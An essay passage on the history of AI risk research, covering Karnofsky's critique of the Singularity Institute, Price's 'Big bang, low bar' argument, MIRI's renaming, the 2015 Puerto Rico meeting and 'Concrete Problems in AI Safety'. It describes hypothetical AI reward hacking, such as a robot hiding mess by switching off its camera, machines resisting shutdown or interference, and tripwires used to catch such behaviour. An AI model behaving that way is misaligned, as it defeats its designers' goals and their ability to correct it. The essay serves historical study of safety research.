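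This isolation could be an effect of the trap, since people whom universities don't welcome have to work somewhere else. But the order of events suggests that this is only part of the explanation, because Yudkowsky and his co-founders set up their institute outside academia in 2000, before academics had paid it enough attention to reject it. Later, isolation and rejection probably reinforced each other. Publishing on a forum made researchers look less like scholars, so they gained less from trying to publish anywhere else.

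Finding out how much The Terminator itself contributed would require comparing AI risk with equally speculative subjects that had no famous film. CSER's 2017 workshop on risk and the culture of science came close to this. Its speakers included researchers on AI risk, nanotechnology risk, geoengineering and cold fusion who felt they had faced reputational problems in their work. Cold fusion and geoengineering have no equivalent film, so a subject can clearly get a bad name without one. But the organisers invited these speakers because they had such problems, so the workshop can't show whether the film made AI risk's problems worse.

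An experiment could isolate the effect better. Reviewers would receive the same technical paper with one of four introductions, assigned at random. The first would motivate the work by the reliability of ordinary software, and the second by the risk of human extinction. The third would add a link to LessWrong, and the fourth a reference to *The Terminator*. If reviewers scored the second version lower than the first, that would show a penalty for the subject, and the other two would show how much the subculture and the film added to it. But the results would describe today's reviewers, and Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. The best evidence for the early period would be confidential referees' reports and grant panels' notes from before 2016, both on AI risk proposals and on equally speculative proposals about other subjects.

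## Was it reasonable to dismiss the early warnings?

Whether it was reasonable to dismiss AI risk research in about 2010 depends partly on what "dismiss" means. A person could laugh at the idea, decline to work on it, or refuse to give money to people who did. In a blog post for the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010), co-founder Holden Karnofsky treated these as separate decisions. He wrote that the risks and benefits of AI were enormous and that "it's a shame that many laugh off such discussion", but also that he didn't think the Singularity Institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

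### Reasons to look elsewhere

Every prediction of human extinction so far has been wrong, but if one had been right, nobody would be alive to record it. Price and his Cambridge colleagues conceded in their Templeton grant application that far more fringe scientific proposals had come to nothing than had proved right. A scientist can examine only a few such claims properly in a career. Ignoring most of the others because colleagues don't take them seriously is sensible, even though it occasionally means missing a correct one.

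AI researchers had another reason for caution. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, a history of AI researchers in the 1970s, mentions over-optimistic forecasts as one cause of the funding "winters" that LeCun feared. A researcher who worried about superintelligence in 2010 had to take seriously the kind of forecast that had embarrassed the field before.

Even someone who took the early warnings seriously would have found little to work on. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn said he wanted research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if its behaviour departed from what its makers expected. He admitted that their value was hard to judge because nobody knew when they would be needed. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his concern, and compared some of the institute's work to trying to design Facebook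 before the internet, or even before the computer.

In October 2013, when the institute was 13 years old, Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that he still needed to describe "a bunch of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible", perhaps with a first draft on Facebook. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) also mentions mathematical work from a workshop the year before, so the institute was doing technical research. But a graduate student who wanted to help would have struggled to find a list of problems to work on.

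### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

In May 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. He had read a very large share of its public writing, and he criticised its argument and its competence.

Karnofsky began with the institute's plan to design a Friendly AI. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the institute built one, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument that it was safe, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes. This is a strong objection to the plan, but it makes advanced AI look more dangerous.

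Karnofsky also thought the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would find the best action and take it. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected that AGI could too, and a tool has no goal that would give it a reason to deceive anyone. He complained that Omohundro had simply defined AI as a system with goals. Hayes and Uther had told Kruel similar things.

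Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute assumed a sudden jump to AGI. He thought specialised systems were more likely to keep improving in one area after another, until they had changed the world so much that any theory written beforehand was useless. He saw a chance of over 90 per cent that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

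His complaints about competence were more concrete. In 2009 someone stole $118,803 from the institute, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. Its staff published little for their number and seemed to spend more time writing LessWrong posts and training people to be rational than on publishing. The staff believed they were unusually rational but had few achievements to show for it. When Karnofsky (2011) asked them to list everything the institute was doing, the first item was a plan for a panel of experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as diet and nutrition.

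The institute accepted much of this. Muehlhauser, by then its executive director, read a draft and said the complaints were generally either correct or mistakes that the institute had never clearly answered. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, he recalled phoning the institute's advisers when he took over. Most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. Three or four people now checked the bank accounts regularly. Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation, and had known it. He conceded less about tools, arguing that getting the mathematics right was not much easier for a "tool" than for an agent, even if the word sounded safer.

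So a donor in 2012 had good grounds for giving to another organisation. But a theft and a thin publication record have no bearing on whether a powerful AI would resist being switched off, and Karnofsky didn't suggest otherwise. He considered reducing the risk of human extinction a fairly promising cause and advised donors who cared about it to set money aside for other organisations.

The lack of endorsements from eminent experts is harder to interpret. Karnofsky took it as evidence against the argument as well as the institute, because he assumed that the best-qualified computer scientists had a strong counterargument and weren't bothering to engage. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* describes how he came to doubt this. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested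 in the subject, or reluctant to discuss it for fear of seeming unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss it. When *Superintelligence* came out, he didn't see any AI researcher use his distinction between tools and agents against it. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise".

Karnofsky relied largely on what friends told him. He was also becoming more sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, in which many people worried about AI. Kruel's interviews show that some researchers had real counterarguments. But if Karnofsky was even roughly right, outsiders had read too much into experts' silence, which counts against a claim only if the experts have examined it.

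### Big bang, low bar

Price (2024) argues that such claims should be examined because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He offered his title, *Big bang, low bar*, as a slogan for this safety rule, which he wanted to become as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

Price drew on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who pointed out that people tolerate different mistakes depending on how much harm the mistakes do. Emergency room doctors treat many patients for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts do the opposite and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Wrongly ignoring a warning of human extinction would be about as harmful as a mistake can be, so Price put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to dismiss the warning.

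His main example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had warned that the seals could fail in cold weather. The company at first recommended a delay, but NASA officials were scornful, and one asked whether he was supposed to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers estimated the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

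For AI, Price suggested a comparison with commercial flying, which has about 100,000 flights a day. Three serious accidents a year would be roughly one for every 10 million flights, and he offered this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that could wipe out humanity. But he moved quickly from the risk people should accept from a finished machine to the probability at which a scientist should start reading about it, and these are different thresholds. Scientists who looked into everything with a 1 in 10 million chance of ending the world would have little time for other work. For cold fusion, he used a more practical threshold of 5 per cent.

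The *Challenger* comparison also fits 2024 better than 2010. Thiokol's engineers had designed the part they were worried about. Price acknowledged that the people warning about AI were less closely connected to the technology, but he could point out that many leading AI scientists shared the concern by the time he wrote. In 2010, a researcher would have heard the concern mainly from philosophers and a small institute with no academic standing.

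### A topic worth studying that nobody wants to study

A made-up numerical example shows how sensible researchers can avoid a topic even though everyone would benefit if someone studied it. One unit is the value of an ordinary research paper.

| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| *p*, the chance that the danger is real | 1% |
| *C*, the researcher's credit if it is real | 100 |
| *E*, the effort of studying it | 2 |
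| *R*, the damage to the researcher's reputation | 3 |
| *H*, the harm that the research would avoid if the danger is real | 10,000 |

A researcher who cares only about a career will study the topic if *p* × *C* is greater than *E* + *R*. Here *p* × *C*, the expected credit, is 1 and *E* + *R* is 5, so the researcher stays away. Society should want the work done if *p* × *H* is greater than *E* + *R*, and here *p* × *H* is 100. If only *p* changes, the researcher will study the topic when the danger is more than 5 per cent likely, while society should want it studied when the danger is more than 0.05 per cent likely. A topic between those two figures is worth studying but bad for a career.

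Stigma accounts for only part of that gap. Even with no damage to reputation, the researcher would give up 2 for an expected credit of 1, and so would still choose something else. The larger problem is that a person who prevents a catastrophe gets very little of the benefit. Stigma changes the researcher's choice only when the danger is between 2 and 5 per cent likely. For less likely dangers, somebody would have to pay people to do the work as well as remove the mockery.

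The sceptics' better arguments concern *H*, the harm the research would prevent rather than the size of the catastrophe. If later researchers would have to redo almost everything, work done in 2010 might prevent only 100 units of harm. Then *p* × *H* is 1, and studying the topic isn't yet worthwhile for society either. Karnofsky made this point with his remark about Facebook, and Ng with his about overpopulation on Mars. It is a good reason to wait if the low estimate of *H* is correct. But finding out whether anyone could do useful work was itself a fairly small project, and some members of the 2009 AAAI panel had wanted to attempt part of it.

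### Tiny probabilities and cold fusion

A well-known weakness of multiplying a probability by a harm is that anyone can make up for a tiny probability by claiming bigger stakes. A one-in-a-billion chance of avoiding a trillion units of harm is worth 1,000 units, so even the wildest story can easily seem worth acting on. People at the Singularity Institute named this problem "Pascal's mugging", yet some of the institute's supporters told Karnofsky that even a minute chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected this argument and noted that Yudkowsky did too.

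Price called the objection reasonable but thought it had little relevance to AI, because people were giving probabilities of disaster that were "very far from tiny". The highly cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey also gave estimates that weren't tiny, though nobody had those figures in 2010.

Price also said that any practical response would have to rely on the expertise of those raising the concern. Relying on expertise is a sensible way to exclude cranks, but it works badly for a subject in a reputation trap, because the experts have stayed away. If Karnofsky was right that no field had the relevant expertise, a careful outsider in 2010 would have had nobody obvious to ask.

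Price's favourite example, cold fusion, shows how hard his rule is to apply. He argued that the world needed clean energy so badly that even a small chance of cold fusion being real deserved serious attention. The biologist Jerry Coyne replied in *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015) that scientists had rejected cold fusion because they rushed to reproduce the effect in 1989 and failed. He added that whoever confirmed it would win a Nobel Prize, which he called an "anti-reputation trap", and that cranks vastly outnumber neglected Galileos.

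In terms of the invented numbers, Coyne was saying that *C* is enormous for cold fusion, so scientists would study it if they thought it had any real chance. That is a good reply to Price, but it doesn't apply to AI risk, because if research prevents a catastrophe, it is hard to prove that the catastrophe would otherwise have happened, and the researchers may get little credit for having been right.

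Google eventually took another look at cold fusion. It spent $10 million, a small sum for a company of its size, on research at several universities and laboratories. In 2019 the team reported in *Nature* that it had found no evidence of the effect. The researchers said they hadn't managed to create the conditions that proponents considered most promising, but had learned useful things about metals loaded with hydrogen. The project was roughly what Price had recommended.

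But his slogan doesn't help anyone decide when to stop looking. By early 2022 Price was at least 80 per cent confident in the claims of Clean Planet, a Japanese company, and asked readers to judge them from a timeline on its website. Most physicists remained sceptical, which seems sound, because after three decades there was still no widely accepted experiment that others could repeat on demand.

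Cold fusion is a poor example, but that doesn't refute the rule it was meant to illustrate. It also differs from AI risk because physicists dismissed cold fusion after trying to reproduce it, whereas many AI researchers dismissed the warnings about superintelligence without reading them and had no experiment they could run to check them.

### Too early to discuss

People had been calling the subject premature for decades. In June 1972, ten men met for five days at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. All but one, a Scottish banker, worked in AI or a related industry. Donald Michie organised the meeting and gave the participants the questionnaire he used for his 1972 poll.

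John McCarthy, who had organised the 1956 workshop where AI got its name, told the others that it was "too early to speculate", but they did so anyway. According to Powell, who used unpublished records of the meeting, they feared that people would lose freedom by handing decisions to machines, and lose control of systems too complex to understand. They also worried about tyrants using computers for surveillance and persuasion, and about "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence". At the end they signed a statement that computer science and automation were already having important social consequences. They said machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and made no commitment to further work.

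Powell calls the claim that 1972 was too early "disingenuous". McCarthy said it was too early to speculate about AI's effects, yet he was confident enough to forecast that it would help people understand the consequences of different policies. Michie was worried about money, because he knew he would lose funding over a report criticising his research, which the mathematician James Lighthill was writing for the British government. Michie's early plans for the meeting, under the title "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker", dealt only with threats. By the time it took place, "implications" had replaced "responsibility" in the title, and the group listed about as many benefits as risks.

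The charge seems fair for McCarthy. It is less convincing for Michie, because Powell's evidence about funding is mostly about timing, and she says only that Lighthill's report might have influenced Michie's priorities. He also proposed a two-year study afterwards and tried in 1974, 1975 and 1976 to hold a second conference. He couldn't get the money or the participants, and most of his colleagues weren't interested.

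The group may also have been partly right about timing. The AI of 1972 was mostly symbolic, meaning that programmers wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Many of the harms the group predicted later came from neural networks, which it hadn't considered, so technical safeguards from 1972 might have suited the wrong kind of machine. Other precautions would have lasted better, such as the procedures for auditing computer programs that Michie recommended in November 1972, which don't depend on how the programs work.

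It is hard to argue with someone who calls a warning "too early" without saying what would have to happen first. The Serbelloni group was waiting for machine intelligence to be "developed to any significant degree", and nobody could tell when that had happened.

### Distraction from present harms

Powell faults the group for concentrating on machines as capable as people. She thinks researchers today make the same mistake and neglect harms that will come sooner, and she doesn't conclude that the group should have worried more about superintelligence. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* agreed that stories about superintelligence might distract people from pressing issues.

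In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors wrote of "fearmongering narratives" and suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price (2023) mentions in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, an early version of his 2024 article, that he and Matthew Connolly had already replied in a letter to *Nature*.

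Price asked why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, since decisions about AI now may limit later choices. He also argued that *Nature* couldn't possibly have had the expertise to dismiss Stuart Russell and other leading scientists with such certainty, and that with so much at stake, its editors needed very strong grounds for telling people to stop talking. The editors did need a better reason than the existence of other problems. But Price accepted that time and money are limited, and a funder who cares about both risks still has to decide how to divide them.

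In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about other harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

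The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants thought were more likely than catastrophe regardless of which headlines they had read. One result in the second experiment did suggest distraction, as people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and they found no such drop in the larger third experiment.

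Hoes had no obvious bias in favour of the people giving the warnings. Her announcement of the paper, which *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes, refers to "sci-fi doom". In a University of Zurich press release, she claimed only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. Five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage, and the experiments measured public concern, not how legislators or research funders spend their time and money.

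In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a study for campaigners, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They found that public concern rose when messages dealt with nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health, and that campaigns centred on extinction had not mobilised people for long. If so, warnings about extinction are unlikely to draw much public attention away from present harms.

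Neither study covers the early period, but the Singularity Institute's budget was so small then that it could hardly have taken much away from research on other harms.

### What later progress changes

By late 2026, AI could do a great deal of intellectual work that some sceptics had thought would be beyond it for centuries. This is strong evidence against the view that the subject could safely wait that long. It doesn't prove the rest of the argument for AI risk, because a machine can be very capable without trying to resist its operators. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) still disputes the whole chain of reasoning from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment.

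Later progress does not show that the sceptics of 2010 reasoned badly, because they had to decide on the evidence they had at the time. Price pointed out that a reckless driver is still reckless after getting home safely. By the same standard, someone can reasonably ignore a warning that later comes true. A researcher who read Omohundro in 2010, concluded that nobody could do anything useful yet and went back to other work acted sensibly. Assuming that the idea was silly because it sounded like a film was not sensible, though busy people judge most unfamiliar ideas in much the same way.

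Some of Karnofsky's 2012 objections have held up better than others. He had expected advanced AI to work as a transparent tool. By 2016 he thought that deep learning made it extremely hard to see how a system reached its answers, and that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for success, might make agents easier to build than tools. His doubts about early theory look stronger. The institute had pictured programmers choosing an AI's goal and writing it down precisely, but developers now train systems on data and can't be sure what goals, if any, the systems have learned. A precise definition of a Friendly goal is therefore less useful than the institute hoped, though the worry about badly chosen goals remains.

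## How did AI risk researchers change their presentation to gain acceptance?

Between 2012 and 2016, people worried about AI renamed their oldest institute, adopted new terms for their subject, recruited better-known people to speak about it, and began to describe the danger as an engineering problem. They often explained their reasons in public, so their aims are easier to establish than their results.

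### New names

In June 2012, a month after Karnofsky's critique, someone at the Singularity Institute asked LessWrong's readers to suggest a better name for it. *Suggest alternate names for the “Singularity Institute”* opens with a possible supporter who sent the institute's summary of its case to an AI researcher and asked whether it was serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and, apparently without reading the summary, sent back a critique of Kurzweil's curves of accelerating technological change, though the summary didn't mention them. The post also mentions a friend in Britain who never used the word when he talked about AI risk, because people he knew thought that sort of singularity "a bit mental".

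Several replies mentioned films. One reader suggested CRISIS, for "Catastrophic Risks in Self Improving Software", and another objected that it sounded like Hollywood and asked for a name that was "bland but respectable". Someone feared that "safety" or "friendliness" would also make newcomers think of Hollywood, and another thought "machine" would remind people of robots. Someone jokingly voted for Cyberdyne Systems, the company that builds Skynet. Several readers liked "Center for AI Safety", the name that Hendrycks's organisation took about ten years later.

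In January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) attributed the change to brand confusion, since it had just sold its annual summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and had agreed to stop using the word "Singularity". In the staff's market research, researchers said that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and that a name should be very general because an organisation's work can change. MIRI added that university departments already followed this rule. Brand confusion can't have been the staff's only motive, because they had been thinking about dropping "Singularity" six months before the sale.

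Some supporters were relieved to lose the old name. In *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, one repeated a joke that "Volcano Lair Doom Institute" would have been cooler, but said the old name gave newcomers "all kinds of weird initial associations". Timelines Wiki credits Muehlhauser's years as director, from 2011 to 2015, with better relations with AI researchers. The new name was only part of that improvement. In the same period the institute moved from what it called "movement-building" to technical research, and its papers may have improved some researchers' opinion of it.

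MIRI next dropped the term "Friendly AI". Readers in the 2012 discussion had worried that outsiders would think it meant making androids that befriend people. MIRI also found the term too narrow because it implied the problem was only about giving a machine good values, when limiting what the machine could do might also help. Its staff still used "Friendly AI" in drafts of their research agenda on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November, according to a comment in *When was the term "AI alignment" coined*. The commenter remembered Stuart Russell suggesting the word. Russell later told someone else in the discussion that he hadn't coined the name, and a little-cited paper from 2002 had already used "value alignment".

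The term "AI alignment" spread slowly. *[Resolved] Who else prefers “AI alignment” to “AI safety”* traces it through a blog that the researcher Paul Christiano renamed, a newsletter and a forum in 2018, and then job titles at OpenAI. Mainstream researchers now use it without embarrassment, which was never true of "Friendly AI". But the term is neutral enough that people use it to mean different things. Russell used it for giving machines objectives that match people's, MIRI for getting good outcomes from powerful AI by whatever technical means work, and others for AI that tries to do what its user wants. Some people on LessWrong complained that "AI safety" had come to include every ethical and security concern about AI. Someone who taught the subject to undergraduates at Smith College still preferred that term because beginners understood it.

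### Borrowed standing

The founders of the Cambridge centre already had good reputations, and they decided early on to use them. Price writes that they wanted the centre to be a "reputational counterweight", using the standing of Cambridge and the centre's supporters to offset the bad reputation that might be keeping certain risks at the fringes of science. He didn't assume that every neglected risk deserved this help. The centre was meant to have respectable people examine them all and find out which needed attention and which could safely be left alone.

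Cambridge's name made the research more respectable, but it also made a story about robots more newsworthy, and headlines about "Terminator studies" appeared as soon as the founders announced their plan. The centre also couldn't answer the complaint that people who worried about AI didn't understand it, because none of its three founders was an AI researcher.

Russell, one of the centre's external advisers, had long been interested in where major advances in AI would lead. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop, "The Big Picture", and came away thinking that few of his colleagues wanted to discuss the long run. His 2009 textbook mentioned both Yudkowsky and Omohundro, as a commenter pointed out in *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*. But he did not press the matter in public until August 2013, when he chaired a panel at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence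 in Beijing.

He called the panel "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?", a title that took AI researchers' ambitions seriously. Bryson (2013), one of the speakers, recalls in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* about 45 minutes of "intense but cordial" discussion. The panellists argued over whether humanity ever really faces existential threats. When an optimist said that disasters destroy only a group of people, Bryson answered, "Groups are getting bigger." Russell wanted AI researchers to organise themselves as biologists had over biological weapons, and to do better than the physicists had. The session was on a Friday afternoon, after the last contributed talks, and the speakers had wondered whether anyone would come. The hall was full, fuller than for many of the plenary sessions. The audience evidently weren't afraid to be seen there, though the turnout doesn't show how many of them agreed with Russell.

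Six months later, Russell told GiveWell why the field was reluctant, and GiveWell published its notes as *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). He said the idea of AI risk had come mainly from science fiction and a fringe of the AI community, usually people without strong technical credentials, so some researchers didn't consider it serious. Others took it as an attack on their field by people who feared technology. Russell thought the researchers had the trade-off wrong, because society would tolerate advanced AI, like nuclear power, only if it seemed safe.

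Russell thought the main obstacle was that nobody had a technical framework to work in, and that a better image wouldn't be enough. He suggested sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two, and expected them to need a few years after that to publish a framework and get some useful results. He thought government funders were unlikely to pay for anything before then.

His most quoted piece came that November. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) compared the danger to the tales of King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie in the lamp, which have no hostile robots and in which people get what they asked for instead of what they wanted. Russell also proposed that AI researchers change the goal of their field from intelligence as such to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". In a passage that the Future of Humanity Institute reproduced, he compared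 this to nuclear fusion research, where containment is part of the job rather than a separate, gloomier subject. Within weeks, the Cambridge centre publicised his argument in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (CSER, 2014), which introduces him as the textbook's author.

How much a prominent researcher's support helps depends on whether the audience respects that researcher. Russell impressed readers of his textbook much more than he impressed Krueger's deep learning colleagues in Montreal, who thought his kind of AI was out of date.

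### A private meeting in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute was less than a year old when it brought AI researchers, economists and lawyers to San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. It titled the meeting "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". By October the institute was calling it an "AI safety conference" on its web page.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists 11 members of the organising committee, most of them AI researchers. They included Russell, his co-author Peter Norvig of Google, the three founders of DeepMind, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical panel of 2009.

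The organisers did not invite any journalists, and they also took care over the order of the sessions. The first themed session was about AI and jobs. A session on when and how people might create human-level AI followed the next morning, and "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" did not come until that afternoon. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel with the science fiction novelist Vernor Vinge.

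The organizers kept the press out and barred participants from sharing each other's remarks without permission, to "facilitate candid and constructive discussions". *Slides online from “The Future of AI”* notes that they didn't make the meeting public until it was over. This suited a subject in a reputation trap, because researchers who were privately worried could find out what others thought without appearing in a newspaper beside a picture of a Terminator. The long free afternoons on the beach probably made these conversations easier too.

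Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, remembers the mood as positive and collegial, according to the Bloomberg Businessweek article *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015) reports that most of the AI researchers there put the chance of human-level AI within their lifetimes above 50 per cent. But the organisers had chosen whom to invite, so these researchers were not a representative sample of the field.

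### A mild letter

On 11 January the institute published an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted just over 70 AI scientists and "AI safety researchers" among the first signatories, and listed Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser as safety researchers. By the time AAAI's magazine printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), nearly 7,000 people had signed it, including many AAAI fellows.

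The text on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) page contains little to object to. It praises AI's potential to help end disease and poverty, and recommends research on how to gain these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". It doesn't specify the pitfalls or use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". Its firmest demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

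A longer document with the same title set out the research. The published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), began with unemployment, the law on self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. It then covered four kinds of technical work: verification (whether engineers built the system correctly), validity (whether they built the right system), security (keeping intruders out) and control (whether people can still fix a system that turns out to be wrong).

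To make their concerns more credible, AI risk researchers borrowed an example from Russell's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner scored on how much dirt it picks up can keep raising its score by emptying its container onto the floor and picking up the same dirt again. Its designers should have scored it on how clean the floor was. This is the kind of badly chosen goal Bostrom was worried about, but in an ordinary household appliance.

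Russell and colleagues waited until the second half of the paper to discuss machines that might surpass people in most mental work. They argued that the chance of this "need not be high, merely non-negligible" to justify a modest investment, as with home insurance. They answered those confident that it would never happen with the example of Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The insurance comparison holds only if research done so early would be useful, which sceptics like Ng doubted.

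Russell and colleagues presented Omohundro's argument about shutdown in calm language. They wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which don't try to avoid being switched off or given a new purpose. They discussed the intelligence explosion last, introducing it mainly with quotations from the 2009 panel and a Stanford study. They mentioned systems that could "threaten humanity" only by quoting the Stanford study.

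Russell and Tegmark wrote very differently for the general public. In spring 2014 they published a newspaper article with Hawking and the physicist Frank Wilczek. The article opened with *Transcendence*, a new Johnny Depp film about a superintelligent machine, and warned that it would be a mistake to dismiss the idea as mere science fiction. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. In his 2015 essay Tegmark called it possibly "the best or worst thing ever to happen to humankind". Russell wrote elsewhere of "species-ending problems".

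Anyone could read the other articles, so this was not exactly concealment, but the letter served a different purpose. LeCun, Bengio and Etzioni all signed it, and they would probably not have signed one that called AI a threat to the species. The research document even quoted Etzioni, who had written with a colleague in 1994 that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe.

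The mild wording did much less to temper the newspaper coverage. Tegmark complained that within a day the media were describing the letter as "apocalyptic" and a warning of a "robot uprising". The institute didn't avoid the publicity, though. Its announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), lists 13 outlets, including the BBC, as sample coverage.

Musk soon gave the institute $10 million for research along the lines of the letter, and by July it had chosen 37 projects. The institute's own year-end review, *2015* (Conn, 2015), cited a Washington Post article arguing that the movement for beneficial AI had gone mainstream.

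### Safety as ordinary engineering

Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in machine learning at Stanford, had taken part in GiveWell's conversation with Russell and gone to Puerto Rico. In June 2015 he published an essay on the long-term and short-term challenges of making AI safe. He wrote it for other AI researchers, in their technical vocabulary, and treated the long-term problems as continuous with the ones they already faced.

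Tom Dietterich, then AAAI's president, and Eric Horvitz took a similar approach that October in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists in all fields. They began with programming errors and cyberattacks, then turned to what they called the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem. If a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, the car shouldn't drive at 125 miles an hour and endanger pedestrians. They doubted there would be an intelligence explosion because it seemed to conflict with what computer scientists know about the difficulty of learning and reasoning. But they accepted that machines redesigning themselves might still make significant jumps in ability, and they wanted research on all these risks. Both men had sat on the 2009 panel, and they now presented a version of the core argument to their profession without suggesting that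 such concerns came from reading too many novels.

The most influential work in this style was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. Most of them worked at Google or OpenAI, and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of a real-world AI system, and described five ways a hypothetical office-cleaning robot could cause such an accident.

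| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a mobile phone as if it were a sweet wrapper, because it can't keep asking people what is theirs |
| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket |
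| Distributional shift | Clean a factory floor with habits it learned in an office |

The first two problems arise because the designers scored the robot on the wrong thing. The third arises because the right score exists but takes too much work to check often, since somebody would have to ask everyone in the office about every object. The last two arise from how the robot learns, and the score may be fine. The robot has to try things to find out what they do, and it may be confidently wrong in a place unlike the one where it trained.

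Side effects show how the paper turned an old worry into a technical question. Suppose the robot earns a reward *R* for cleaning. A simple way to protect the vase is to subtract a penalty for changing the room:

*R* − *λ* × *d*(room now, room at the start)

Here *d* measures how different two states of the room are, and *λ* sets how much the difference matters. But this robot would have a reason to stop anybody else from changing the room as well, including a person who wanted to move the vase. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing:

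*R* − *λ* × *d*(room now, room now if the robot had stayed idle)

That removes the reason to interfere with other people. Researchers still have to choose *d* so that a broken vase counts for a lot and a slightly warmer carpet for almost nothing, and they have to define "doing nothing" for a robot halfway down a staircase. The machine that resists people's interference is much like Omohundro's chess robot, but here the resistance is a flaw in a formula that a graduate student can try to fix.

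"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggested experiments. One was to ask a simulated robot to move a block through a room full of vases, rearranged each time, and see whether it learned to avoid them without being told. For reward hacking, the paper suggested "tripwires", an idea Tallinn had put to Karnofsky in 2011. Designers would deliberately leave a weakness that a well-behaved system has no reason to exploit, and stop any system that exploited it. The 2016 paper listed this among things to try on existing software. In 2017 a group at DeepMind built small simulated worlds to test several of the paper's five problems.

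"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledged that public discussion had highlighted extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent system with a badly specified objective, and cited Bostrom's book. It argued that people could discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, and that invoking them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". It started from practical problems with current methods instead.

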